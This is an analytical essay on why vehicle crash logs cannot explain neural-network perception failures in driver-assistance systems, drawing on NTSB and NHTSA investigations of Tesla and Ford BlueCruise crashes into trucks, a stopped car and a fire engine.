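# Why crash logs cannot explain neural-network perception failures

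## What a camera-based perception system computes and what a crash log keeps

A driver-assistance system uses sensors and software to do part of the driving, such as holding a lane or keeping a distance, while a person stays responsible for the rest. Many of these systems find other road users with cameras and a perception network, a neural network that turns images into estimates of where objects, lanes and free space are. Engineers train this network instead of writing rules for recognising a truck. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels on a large collection of images. When a car with such a system hits something in plain view, investigators retrieve whatever its computers recorded. They can often tell from those records that the system did not react, but seldom why.

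On 3 March 2024 in Philadelphia, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using Ford's hands-free mode, BlueCruise, struck a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on this crash and a similar one in San Antonio, Texas, prints the Ford's log alongside pictures from its forward camera. One second before impact, the log entry for the vehicle ahead reads "No vehicle", but the picture from the same moment shows a car about 100 feet away in the Ford's lane, with what looks like a person standing next to it.

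That mismatch is not necessarily a malfunction. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system on the scale set by the engineering standards body SAE International, which means that it steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and step in when needed. Automated driving in the stricter sense starts at Level 3. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (NTSB, 2017) quotes a federal policy that draws the line at whether the system relies on the human driver while it is operating. An explanation of a Level 2 crash therefore has to cover two failures, the software's and the driver's. In Philadelphia, NTSB attributed the driver's lack of response to alcohol or drugs, speeding, and disengagement that probably involved a phone. Ford told the board that it did not expect current camera-and-radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at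 highway speed. The miss may therefore lie within the product's known limits, but it still has a cause somewhere in the chain of computation, and deciding who should have braked does not identify that cause.

### From light to brake command

Manufacturers' designs differ, but systems that output a list of objects usually follow the same steps. The example object here is the rear of a stopped truck.

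The camera's sensor collects light for a few thousandths of a second and turns it into a grid of brightness values. Where low sun or a headlight drives those values to their maximum, the grid records no shapes, and no later step can restore them. If the camera takes 30 images a second, for example, a new grid arrives about every 33 milliseconds, and the computer soon overwrites older grids with newer ones.

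The perception network then passes the grid through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights, and $h$ is the output passed to the next layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to arrangements of these that helped separate vehicles from background during training. The network learns these features in training without anyone choosing them. A single image can produce millions of feature values, and the chip reuses their memory for the next image. None of the records that the safety board describes from the Mach-E crashes contains these values.

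The last layers propose regions of the image that might hold an object and attach a raw number $z$ to each, which the network commonly squeezes into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A raw value of −0.8, for instance, becomes a score of 0.31. Software compares the score with a fixed threshold, drops candidates that score below it, and passes the rest on as detections. A lower threshold would catch more trucks but also mistake more shadows and bridges for trucks. The system usually keeps no record of the candidates it drops.

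Each detection covers a single moment, and an object detected in one image may be missed in the following one. The next piece of software links detections across successive images into a track, which has a position and a speed. It may require several detections in a row before it treats an object as real. It keeps a short memory of earlier frames, which it also discards.

The next step, sensor fusion, combines the camera's output with that of radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and may require them to agree. The 2015 Tesla Model S that drove into a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, in 2016 had such a requirement. According to NTSB, if the camera detected an object in the car's path but could not classify it as a vehicle, automatic emergency braking (AEB) would act only if the radar also detected the object. In the Mach-E, fusion gave the vehicle ahead a confidence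 level from 0 to 5, and AEB required a 5. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up echoes from overpasses and bridge abutments, so manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary object that only the radar detects.

Finally, a planner uses the surviving tracks to work out a path and a speed, while AEB and forward collision warning (FCW), which only alerts the driver, check how many seconds remain before a collision. If too few remain, they send a request to the brakes or the dashboard. The Mach-E in Philadelphia logged a request for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, but NTSB could not tell whether the driver received the warning, because the module does not record whether requests are carried out.

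The chain's perception state is everything it holds at a given moment: input images, scores, detections, tracks, and the memory of earlier frames. Some newer designs, called end-to-end driving networks, go from images to a driving path without requiring a list of objects in between, so there may not even be a "No vehicle" output to log.

### What the car keeps

Investigators use "log" to mean several different things. The event data recorder (EDR), usually part of the airbag module, is meant to show how the car moved. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, describes the recorder's purpose as helping investigators understand speed, braking and throttle just before a crash. The minimum recording is 5 seconds at two samples a second (2 Hz), rising to 20 seconds at 10 Hz under a requirement that phases in from September 2028. The vehicle log is the manufacturer's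 own, wider record of system status, warnings, driver inputs and some perception outputs, in whatever form the manufacturer chooses. The car may also store images or video.

| Record | What it holds | Span | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR, Mach-E | Speed and pedals; steering angle and acceleration; whether AEB was on and whether it requested braking | 5 s before the crash | 5 Hz for speed and pedals, 10 Hz for steering and acceleration |
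| Vehicle log, Mach-E BlueCruise module | Distance, type and confidence level of the vehicle ahead; FCW and AEB status | 2 s before, 3.8 s after | 5 Hz |
| Stored images, same module | The road ahead, at 120 by 160 pixels | 2 s before to 3 s after | 1 Hz |
| Vehicle log, Mach-E data sent to Ford | Speed, system status, alerts, lane markings | Drives on highways that Ford has approved for hands-free use | 1 Hz |
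| Vehicle log, 2015 Model S | Speed, steering, pedals, system states, distance to the vehicle ahead | Typically the car's lifetime | Fixed for some values, on change for others |

In a Tesla, the Autopilot computer can also save a package of video and driver-assistance data, called a snapshot, around the time of a crash. Unlike an EDR, a snapshot combines images with system data.

A crash record can cover many hours and still contain little detail about what the system perceived. The Williston car had no EDR, but Tesla supplied 42 hours of its data, with 53 variables and 42 kinds of error message. NTSB found no record in that data that the system had identified the truck. Investigators also recovered images from the car's memory card, but these had no timestamps and came from an earlier, unrelated event. The Mach-E's BlueCruise module did keep images from the crash, but over a far shorter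 period. At 30 images a second, its camera would have taken about 60 in the last two seconds, and the module kept three, including the one at impact. Each has 19,200 pixels, about 1/64 as many as the picture the San Antonio car kept of its driver.

The module's entries also need interpreting. The Mach-E tracks several objects at once but records only the vehicle ahead in its own lane. When it finds nothing within 150 metres, it writes "No vehicle" but fills the vehicle-type field with "Moving" by default, so the same row can contain both entries. The confidence field is even harder to interpret. In the Philadelphia log, it is 0 two seconds before impact, when the system detected a moving car at 71 metres (probably one that had just swerved round the Elantra). It is also 0 throughout the run of "No vehicle" entries and at 0.4 seconds before impact, when the system finally detected a stationary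 car at 15 metres.

The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car recorded no data on its crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of electrical power was the cause, which is plausible. Manufacturers told NHTSA that EDRs hold pre-crash data in temporary memory and need reserve power to move it to permanent storage if the car's electrical system fails. The data that the San Antonio car sent wirelessly to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. Even intact records may be unreadable without the manufacturer's help. Fortune's *A Feature of Tesla Cars Makes Crashes Especially Hard to Solve* (2018) reported that the safety board needed Tesla's help to decode the data from a fatal 2018 crash in California. Ford had to decrypt the Mach-E modules.

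### One entry, many causes

Suppose, though, that the log survives, that investigators can read it, and that every entry is accurate. There is still an obstacle, and it has to do with logic rather than storage. The argument runs:

1. Many different perception states produce the same logged output.
2. The log keeps the output and not the state.
3. So the log alone cannot select the state that occurred.

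In a hypothetical example of the first premise, four cars of the same model approach the side of a trailer that blocks the road. All four have a confidence threshold of 0.5, and none of them brakes.

- In one car, low sun has saturated the image. The trailer is a white blank, and no candidate region scores above 0.05.
- In another the image is sharp, but the trailer has an unfamiliar flat side with no visible wheels. The network gives it 0.31, and the threshold removes it.
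- In another the network scores the trailer at 0.62, which passes. The tracker wants three detections in a row, the next two images score 0.46 and 0.44, and the tracker drops the object.
- In the last car the camera detects the trailer steadily at 0.8. The radar software has filed the echo as an overhead sign, the fusion rule demands agreement, and the radar vetoes the camera.

All four logs contain the same entry, no vehicle ahead and no braking requested, but each failure needs a different repair. The glare requires a different camera or exposure setting, the flat trailer requires different training data, and the other two require changes to a tracking rule and a fusion rule. In the car with the radar veto, the perception network worked correctly, so retraining it would not fix the fault.

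Probability theory gives the same result a little more exactly. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two states that would each certainly have produced the logged entry $e$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(s_1 \mid e)}{P(s_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(s_1)}{P(s_2)}$$

The entry rules out every state that would have produced a different entry, and there can be many of these. It does not change the relative odds of the states that remain. An investigator who reads "No vehicle" and concludes that the network failed to recognise the trailer is relying on a belief from outside the log about how such systems usually fail, though that belief may be a good one.

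Engineers who build fault monitors for self-driving cars face the same difficulty while the car is still moving. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) describe a perception system as a network of modules (such as a camera detector, a lidar detector and a fusion step) and their outputs. They separate fault detection, which is knowing that something has gone wrong, from fault identification, which is knowing where. In their account, an outside test can check outputs directly but can rarely measure whether a module is failing. They also show that the maximum number of simultaneous faults a monitor can uniquely identify depends on how much redundancy the system has. Their method compares several outputs, so it cannot work on a log that has only a single line about the vehicle ahead.

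A more detailed log can bring investigators closer to a cause, as the Philadelphia record shows. The BlueCruise module recorded the fused result, a separate forward-camera entry that read "Not detected" under threats, and normal entries for camera blockage. NTSB inferred from these entries that the late detection of the Elantra most likely came from the radar, and that the system may not have treated a radar signal alone as sufficient for emergency braking. But "Not detected" under threats could mean either that the camera network produced no detection of the Elantra or that it detected the car and later software classified it as harmless.

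Crash summaries can easily lose the distinction between a system's response and its cause. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tabulates four fatal crashes in which an automated system missed or disregarded something in its path. It notes under the table that the entries describe how the system responded and are "not necessarily the causal faults".

### Why reading the software is not enough

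All software can fail in ways that its output does not reveal. But with ordinary code, an engineer who has narrowed the search can open the file and read the rule. In the invented example, the tracker's source code contains a line that requires three detections in a row, probably with a comment explaining it. The line has a purpose, and the engineer can judge whether that purpose was sensible.

Bansal and colleagues give a simple case of what such legibility buys. Say that a lidar algorithm detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

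$$y \ge ax + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the sensor. With invented values of 0.001 for $a$ and 0.02 metres for $b$, an obstacle 10 centimetres high comes into range at 80 metres. If the car then misses a half-metre box at 50 metres, the rule itself had predicted a detection, so the fault must lie in the code or in some condition that the rule takes for granted. Each possibility is something an engineer can go and check. A perception network offers no such statement to hold it to. It has captured correlations between training images and their labels, and no single weight has a stated purpose. Nobody can point to the one that is wrong.

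The contrast between hand-written perception algorithms and neural networks is one of degree. Hand-written algorithms can also behave unexpectedly, as Antonante and colleagues note, and Bansal and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they call neural networks "inherently" unverifiable, since they also cite methods that verify networks over small sets of inputs. Besides, verification means checking that a network will behave properly on every input of some class, whereas a crash investigator wants to know about one input on one night, which should be easier.

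A serious objection is that a perception network, unlike a dead driver's thoughts, can be fully inspected and rerun, so there is nothing left to explain. The manufacturer has every weight on file, and running the same software on the same image produces the same 0.31, apart from rounding differences between chips.

The objection is right that repeatability lets engineers investigate a failure. They can replay it by running the recorded sensor data through the same software again, or run a counterfactual test, which is a replay with one thing changed. A replay needs the original data and the exact software version, so a few thumbnails at one per second are not enough. The claim that nobody could ever find out why a network missed a truck is therefore too strong, but the argument from the log does not depend on it. A complete list of the multiplications that led to 0.31 is still not an explanation.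 *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) treats an explanation as information, presented intelligibly, that gives a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. The list has millions of arithmetically correct steps, but it does not show whether the trailer would have scored 0.7 with its wheels visible. To learn that, someone with access to the weights has to change the picture and run the network again.

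### The four questions

"Why did the car not see the truck?" thus bundles together several questions that need different evidence:

1. What did the system output?
2. At which stage did it lose the object?
3. Which feature of the scene made the difference?
4. Why did training leave the network sensitive to that feature?

A good vehicle log can be enough to answer the question about output. Finding the stage where the loss happened requires intermediate results, such as scores below the threshold, tracks that the software dropped, and each sensor's report before fusion. Identifying the feature of the scene responsible requires counterfactual tests, because a scene has many features and a record of one crash doesn't show what would have happened if one of them had been different. The question about training applies only if the loss happened in a learned part of the system, so it does not arise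 for the invented car with the radar veto.

For the Philadelphia crash, the log gives the system's output five times a second for the last two seconds. The stage at which perception failed is known only in part. Something went wrong on the camera side, and then a fusion step did not treat what was probably a radar signal as reliable. Several features of the scene could have contributed, but none has been established as a cause. It was dark, the Elantra stood between two street lamps at a slight angle and off-centre in its lane, a person was next to it, and another car had swerved out of the way shortly before. NTSB could not establish when that car changed lanes, because the log covers only two seconds, so it is also uncertain how long the Elantra had been in the camera's view. No recorder in the car could have captured the training, because it took place earlier on other computers and the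 car received only the resulting weights.

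## Crossing trucks: Williston 2016 and Delray Beach 2019

In two very similar fatal crashes in Florida, a Tesla drove under the side of a semitrailer that was crossing its road. Both drivers were using Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or follows the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The car at Williston in 2016 stored no images of the crash, while the car at Delray Beach in 2019 stored video. If more detailed records were enough to explain why Autopilot missed a trailer, the later crash should be much better understood.

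### Williston: a log without pictures

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck travelling west on US Highway 27A turned left across the eastbound lanes. A 2015 Model S coming the other way hit the right side of the semitrailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. His last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph.

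The truck was in plain view. NTSB calculated a sight distance of 1,132 feet from a crest in the road to the point of impact, which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. NHTSA's two estimates are lower. Its on-site study of the crash, *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), put the perceived crest 740 feet from the intersection, just under seven seconds away at 74 mph. Its defect investigation, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), estimated that the truck was visible for at least seven seconds. Even the shortest of these times would have been ample for a driver watching the road.

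The car's log shows that the demand for motor torque began to fall about 9.7 seconds before impact, because the car was now going downhill. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both on, but NTSB found no event from either after that point, and no other event indicating that the car had detected the truck. The cruise control had also detected no vehicle ahead for the last 1 minute 35 seconds.

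The entry for a vehicle ahead could have been blank even if the network detected the truck. NHTSA's crash investigator presumed that the entry covered only vehicles directly in the Tesla's path, out to about 671 feet. If so, a truck waiting in the median would have left it blank even if the network had detected it. A trailer already across the lane could also have left it blank if the network detected the trailer but the software that processed its output did not accept it as a vehicle to follow.

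NTSB concluded that the automated system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". The claim about design has independent support from the manufacturers and from track tests. The claim that the system "did not" identify the truck rests on the absence of a log entry. It is a safe description of what the car did, since no function acted on the truck, but a weaker description of the network, which may have produced low scores or brief detections that the log had no field for.

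Outsiders had little chance to investigate further. A Tesla representative removed the logs before NHTSA's crash team heard of the crash, and the team later worked from a translated copy. NTSB also had to rely on Tesla's software to retrieve and interpret the data, and afterwards recommended a standard set of data that investigators could read.

### The bright-sky account

Tesla gave its explanation of the crash in a post on 30 June 2016, a day after learning of NHTSA's investigation. WRAL TechWire reprinted the post, and the University of Waterloo quotes its central sentence, in which Tesla says that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky".

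This is a claim about which feature of the scene made the difference, and the mechanism is plausible because a white surface has only a faint edge against a sky of similar brightness. The conditions partly fit. The weather was clear, and the sun was high and behind the car, so it would have lit the side of the trailer facing the camera. But the sun was therefore not shining into the lens, and a witness told NTSB that glare was not a problem. If brightness played a part, it was probably through low contrast rather than a saturated image.

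Nothing that investigators recovered can confirm that low contrast between the trailer and the sky caused the miss. Without an image of the crash, nobody could measure the contrast. Even with a measurement, establishing the cause would require a counterfactual test with the trailer or the sky darkened.

Tesla soon gave a fuller explanation that attributed the failure partly to radar. It told Electrek that since January 2016 Autopilot had applied emergency braking for "any interruption of the ground plane" in the car's path if a consistent radar signature confirmed it. Tesla said that at Williston the truck's high white side combined with a radar signature that would have looked very similar to an overhead sign.

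The radar part of this explanation is plausible because automotive radar measures how fast an object is approaching. A truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the road, so the radar measures it approaching at the car's own speed of 74 mph, the same as a fixed sign. Software that discards signs to avoid braking for them may also discard the truck.

Tesla's two statements are compatible, but they describe different failures. According to the post, the camera system missed the trailer. In the statement to Electrek, Tesla also described problems with the radar reading and the rule for combining the sensors, and left it unclear whether the camera missed the trailer completely. Better training images might fix a camera failure without fixing the radar problem. The phrase "would have looked" also suggests that Tesla was inferring the radar reading from how radar generally behaves,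 not reporting it from the log.

### What the system was meant to do

Mobileye, which supplied the Model S's image-processing chip, gave a different explanation. In the statement that prompted Tesla's reply to Electrek, its spokesman said that emergency braking systems of the time were meant for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018. Tesla likewise told NHTSA in writing that FCW and AEB were designed for slow, slowing or stopped vehicles facing roughly the same way as the car. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none indicated that its AEB systems up to model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing vehicles.

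Shortly after the crash, the agency also ran track tests with a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300. It drove each car towards lead vehicles that were stopped, moving or slowing down, using manual driving, adaptive cruise control, and adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these rear-end scenarios, but neither responded effectively when a realistic artificial vehicle crossed the road or turned left across their path. An earlier NHTSA-sponsored project, which reported in 2011, had encountered the same difficulty. A crossing target is in the sensors' view only briefly, and a system tuned to brake for it may also brake when nothing is in the way.

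These tests weaken the bright-sky account. NHTSA's description of them mentions neither a white trailer nor a bright sky, so the object's movement across the road seems to have been enough to keep both cars from braking. White paint may have made matters worse at Williston, but the Model S probably would not have braked for a dark trailer either. The tests measured only braking, so a car that detects a crossing target in every image but ignores it by design would get the same result as one that never detects it.

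NHTSA came closer than any other investigator of the crash to explaining the role of training. It reported that Mobileye's chip classified objects using a large dataset of images of the rears of vehicles. A footnote adds that the side of a tractor-trailer would not be a "true" target in that dataset, and that the trailer was not moving in the direction that the radar was designed to detect. Training on tail lights, bumpers and rear doors does little to raise the score for the long, flat side of a trailer. But this explanation is general, and the footnote does not give the score that this trailer received.

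The Model S could also brake for an unclassified object if camera and radar both detected it. This feature was available when adaptive cruise control was on, as it was at Williston, and Tesla's phrase "any interruption" seems to cover a trailer across the road. A dataset of vehicle rears explains why the system did not classify the trailer as a vehicle, but not why it also failed to brake for the trailer as an unclassified object.

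NHTSA asked Tesla how the system recognised objects, how it combined data from its sensors, and about "track maturity", roughly how well established a track must be before the software relies on it. The public copy of Tesla's answers has no legible reply to that question or to another about what the car logs, apparently because of redaction. In January 2017 the agency closed the investigation without identifying a defect.

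### Delray Beach: the same collision with video

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm's private driveway onto US 441 in Delray Beach without fully stopping at the stop sign. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the truck was moving at about 11 mph. A 2018 Model 3 travelling at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and went underneath, killing the driver. He had switched on adaptive cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no hands on the wheel. It gave no collision warning and did not brake.

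This time Tesla supplied an EDR report, the vehicle log, about six seconds of video from the forward-facing camera, and stills from all eight of the car's cameras. From the video, NTSB could estimate how fast the truck was going and see it crossing in the driver's forward view. The board judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

The board's measurements also allow a rough estimate of how long the truck was in the way. The truck was 68.4 feet long, including its 53-foot trailer, so about 42 feet of it had passed the car's line of travel by the time of impact. At a steady 11 mph, or 16 feet a second, that takes about 2.6 seconds. The truck was visible beside the lane before then, but it was in the lane for only two or three seconds, during which the car covered about 260 feet.

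The Delray Beach crash happened in much dimmer light than the Williston crash. It was four minutes before the start of civil twilight, the period before sunrise when there is enough natural light for ordinary outdoor activity. There was some ambient light but no artificial lighting near the intersection. The trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge and amber marker lights. Delray Beach shows that a crash of this kind can happen without a bright sky, but it doesn't rule out the bright sky as a cause at Williston, because the two cars had different camera systems.

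### What "not consistently" leaves open

After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla told NTSB that the vision system did not "consistently detect and track" the truck as an object or threat while it crossed, and that no object the vision system detected ever matched the radar data. This is more than anyone learned about Williston, because it places at least part of the trouble in perception, before any decision to brake. But it is Tesla's own summary, and NTSB prints no record of individual detections that a reader could use to check it.

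"Not consistently" covers almost everything between never and nearly always. If the camera took 30 images a second, for example, the truck was in the lane for about 80 of them, and the phrase would fit a network that detected it in 5 scattered images as well as one that detected it in 70. A network with 5 detections has probably hardly learned what a trailer looks like from the side. If it made 70, it has learned this well enough, and the question is what was different about the other 10 images, or why the tracking software could not fill in the missed detections.

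The scores would help separate these cases, but the published account doesn't include them. If the threshold were 0.5, a truck that repeatedly scored 0.48 and a truck that scored 0.05 would both count as missed, but a slightly lower threshold would have caught only the truck at 0.48.

Tesla's wording also combines several stages of processing. A failure to "detect and track" could mean that the network produced few detections, or that it produced plenty and the tracking software failed to link them. "Object or threat" is even less specific. Software might correctly track a truck as an object but not treat it as a threat because it predicts that the truck will clear the lane in time. In that case, the perception network worked correctly and the prediction was wrong.

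The missing radar match is just as ambiguous. The radar may have received no usable echo from the trailer, or a strong one that the software classified as a fixed structure. Both sensors may have detected something, but at positions or times too far apart for the software to match the detections. If the camera's detections were intermittent, the missing match may not be a separate fault, since the radar would often have had no camera detection to match.

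Video of the truck is not enough to tell which of these possibilities occurred, because it shows what was in front of the camera but not how the network responded. Tesla could in principle have replayed the images through the same software version and read the network's scores, but NTSB describes no such test.

### How far the design limit explains the miss

Tesla again pointed to design, telling NTSB that FCW and AEB were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. The board accepted design limitations as the reason the car neither warned nor braked. This convincingly explains why the car did not brake. It agrees with the track tests and with what the rest of the industry told NHTSA after Williston, and NHTSA's own collision-warning tests went no higher than 45 mph.

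But it has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to know about the network. If AEB ignores crossing vehicles by design, it does nothing whether or not the network detects the truck:

$$P(\text{no braking} \mid \text{truck detected}) \approx P(\text{no braking} \mid \text{truck missed}) \approx 1$$

To the extent that the design limit explains why the car did not brake, the lack of braking is not evidence of whether the system detected the truck. The limit on braking also does not explain the inconsistent detection that Tesla described.

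A defender of the design-limit explanation could reply that design decisions also affect perception. Engineers who do not intend a car to brake for crossing trucks have less reason to collect and label pictures of them, and a network trained on few such pictures will detect the trucks badly. This argument is probably partly right, and NHTSA's footnote about vehicle rears somewhat supports it for the Mobileye chip.

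A shortage of training images explains Delray Beach less well. NTSB reports nothing comparable about the images used to train the Model 3's network. And if "not consistently" means that the network detected the truck some of the time, as the phrase suggests, it had learned something about trucks seen from the side. A general shortage of training images would not explain why it succeeded on one image and failed on the next, which would require comparing the images and their scores.

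### Probable cause and the four questions

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Williston crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

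For Delray Beach, NTSB repeated most of this and added two failures. Tesla had not limited Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA had not developed a way to verify that manufacturers impose such limits. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but this five-mile stretch of US 441 had 34 intersecting roads and driveways. Tesla had argued in another investigation that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

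Neither statement mentions the camera, the radar or the network's training. The omission is defensible because the NTSB investigates to prevent further crashes, and a driver watching the road, or software that refuses to engage on roads with cross traffic, would prevent this kind of crash whatever the network does. But a probable cause that is sound for that purpose can still leave most of the perception failure unexplained.

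| Question | Williston | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system output? | No vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds; no FCW or AEB event | No FCW or AEB activation; according to Tesla, no consistent detection or track |
| At which stage did it lose the truck? | Unknown; Tesla's statements point to the camera and the radar | Partly in the vision system, with no radar match, according to Tesla; exact stage unknown |
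| Which feature of the scene made the difference? | Tesla named the white side and bright sky; no test reported | None identified; Tesla made a general remark about unusual vehicle shapes |
| Why did training leave the network sensitive to it? | NHTSA pointed to a dataset of vehicle rears; effect on this trailer not measured | Not addressed |

The better records at Delray Beach improved the answers about output and stage. But there is less public information about the scene and training for Delray Beach than for Williston, despite the Delray Beach video. The little available on those two points for Williston came from Tesla's statements and NHTSA's knowledge of how Mobileye's chip worked, neither of which depended on anything the car had recorded.

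Crashes of this type continued after 2019. In July 2023 a Tesla went under a tractor-trailer near Warrenton, Virginia, killing its driver, and a reported crash in Illinois involved a 2025 Tesla. Similar collisions are not evidence of the same perception fault. A 2025 Tesla does not run the same network as a 2015 Model S, so even if a dataset of vehicle rears explains the Williston crash, it may not explain the one in Illinois.

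## Stationary obstacles: the Culver City fire engine and the Mountain View barrier, 2018

In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the back of a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. Tesla had told NHTSA that it designed FCW and AEB for slow, slowing or stopped vehicles facing roughly the same way as the car, so this crash is much harder to defend than those with the Florida trailers, where carmakers could say they had never meant emergency braking for crossing traffic. Two months later, another Tesla on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. NTSB included "system limitations" in the official cause of the Mountain View crash but not the Culver City one, and a separate finding attributed those limitations to the vision software. Neither of NTSB's accounts draws on images from the car's own camera.

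### Culver City, second by second

At about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January, a 2014 Tesla Model S was heading south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire engine responding to a crash on the other side of the freeway was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The Tesla struck the fire engine's left rear corner. No one was in the fire engine, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

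The NTSB's August 2019 brief, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, uses the vehicle log to reconstruct the last 15 seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | The Tesla speeds up from 9 to 18 mph, 30 to 46 feet behind another vehicle |
| 7 to 4 s | It holds 21 mph behind a different vehicle, and the gap shrinks from 148 to 108 feet |
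| 4 to 3 s | The vehicle ahead moves into the lane to the right |
| 3 to 0.5 s | With no vehicle ahead, the Tesla accelerates towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 s | The system detects a stationary object in the car's path, and FCW alerts the driver by sight and sound |
| 0 s | Impact at 30.9 mph, with no AEB and no braking or steering by the driver |

Engineers call the manoeuvre in the third row a cut-out, meaning that a vehicle moves aside and uncovers a stationary one. Fortune (2019) reported from NTSB records that the vehicle ahead changed lanes just before reaching the fire engine, and the speeds in the log are consistent with this. A car that accelerates steadily from 21 to 31 mph over three seconds covers about 115 feet, and a fourth second at 21 mph adds another 31 feet. The fire engine was therefore roughly 115 to 145 feet away when the lane ahead of the Tesla cleared.

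At 21 mph, the Tesla had plenty of room to stop, since hard braking on a dry road would have taken about 18 feet. By the time the warning sounded, the car was about 22 feet from the fire engine and traveling at about 30 mph, a speed that takes nearly 40 feet to stop from. The acceleration also roughly doubled the car's kinetic energy. The missed detection caused that acceleration, because the cruise control treated the absence of a detected vehicle ahead as a clear road.

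According to a footnote in the brief, "Data from the camera were not available," which limits any explanation of the failure. The log shows when the system as a whole detected a stationary object, but not whether the camera, the radar or both detected it. It also doesn't show whether the perception network had been giving the fire engine a middling score for three seconds or had produced nothing until the last moment. Without the images, nobody could replay the approach to find out.

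### Why radar software discounted stationary objects

For an object that stands still at an angle $\theta$ from the car's direction of travel, the closing speed that radar measures depends only on that angle and the car's own speed $v$:

$$v_{\text{closing}} = v\cos\theta$$

The software can easily use $v$ to pick out the echoes from stationary things. Telling those things apart is much harder, because a parked fire engine straight ahead has the same closing speed as a drain cover or a distant sign over the lane.

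A radar could distinguish an overhead sign from a truck by height, but many car radars of the period measured height poorly or not at all. From 150 metres away, a sign 5 metres above the sensor is less than 2 degrees higher than a truck's bumper. At 30 metres the difference is more than 9 degrees, and the sign's echo weakens as the sign leaves the radar beam. Software can therefore distinguish the two more reliably if it waits until the car is closer, but that leaves less distance for braking.

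Manufacturers tolerated this to avoid false alarms. Suppose a car passes under 50 signs and bridges an hour, and its software mistakes one in a thousand of them for an obstacle. The car would then brake hard for nothing once every 20 hours of driving, possibly with a truck close behind. Bridges are far more common than vehicles parked in a fast lane, so it was tempting to wait for the camera to confirm a stationary echo.

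The NTSB does not describe how the Culver City car's radar software handled stationary echoes, saying only that stationary objects are a challenge for the makers of these systems. After the Williston crash, Tesla said that the trailer's radar echo would have looked much like an overhead sign's. This suggests that the company filtered out some stationary echoes on the same generation of hardware, although it had updated the software since then.

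### Four explanations for one log

At least four explanations fit the Culver City log. One, which NTSB stresses, is that a stationary vehicle is in view only briefly after a cut-out. NTSB cites 2018 tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, which examined driver assistance in ten car models, including the Model S, and included cut-outs. Several models performed inadequately in tests with stationary vehicles, which were difficult for AEB even when no other car had been hiding them. The problem was thus common across the industry and not specific to fire engines. But a camera taking 30 images a second, for example, would have captured about 90 images of the uncovered fire engine in three seconds. Lack of time therefore explains the crash only if the software was slow to act on what those images contained.

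Another possible explanation is the fire engine's shape. Tesla told NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent the system from classifying a vehicle as a target or threat. NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019) describes the fire engine as "canted left facing", so a camera behind it would have captured part of its left side as well as its rear. If the network had learned mostly from the rears of vehicles, as NHTSA reported of Mobileye's chip after the Williston crash, an angled fire engine may well have scored lower than a sedan parked straight, but no score survives to confirm this.

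Radar filtering is also a good candidate, but it can't be the whole explanation. In NHTSA's track tests after Williston, a 2015 Model S avoided a collision in most of the rear-end scenarios, some of which used a stopped car. That result is hard to reconcile with a filter that discards every stationary echo regardless of what the camera detects. If radar filtering played a part at Culver City, something must also have kept the camera from overriding it in time.

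According to Tesla, the sensor fusion rule required the radar and camera to agree before AEB would brake. A warning without braking is consistent with only one sensor having detected the fire engine, or with both having detected it and the software failing to match them, much as Tesla later described at Delray Beach. It is also consistent with the two sensors being about to agree when the car hit the fire engine.

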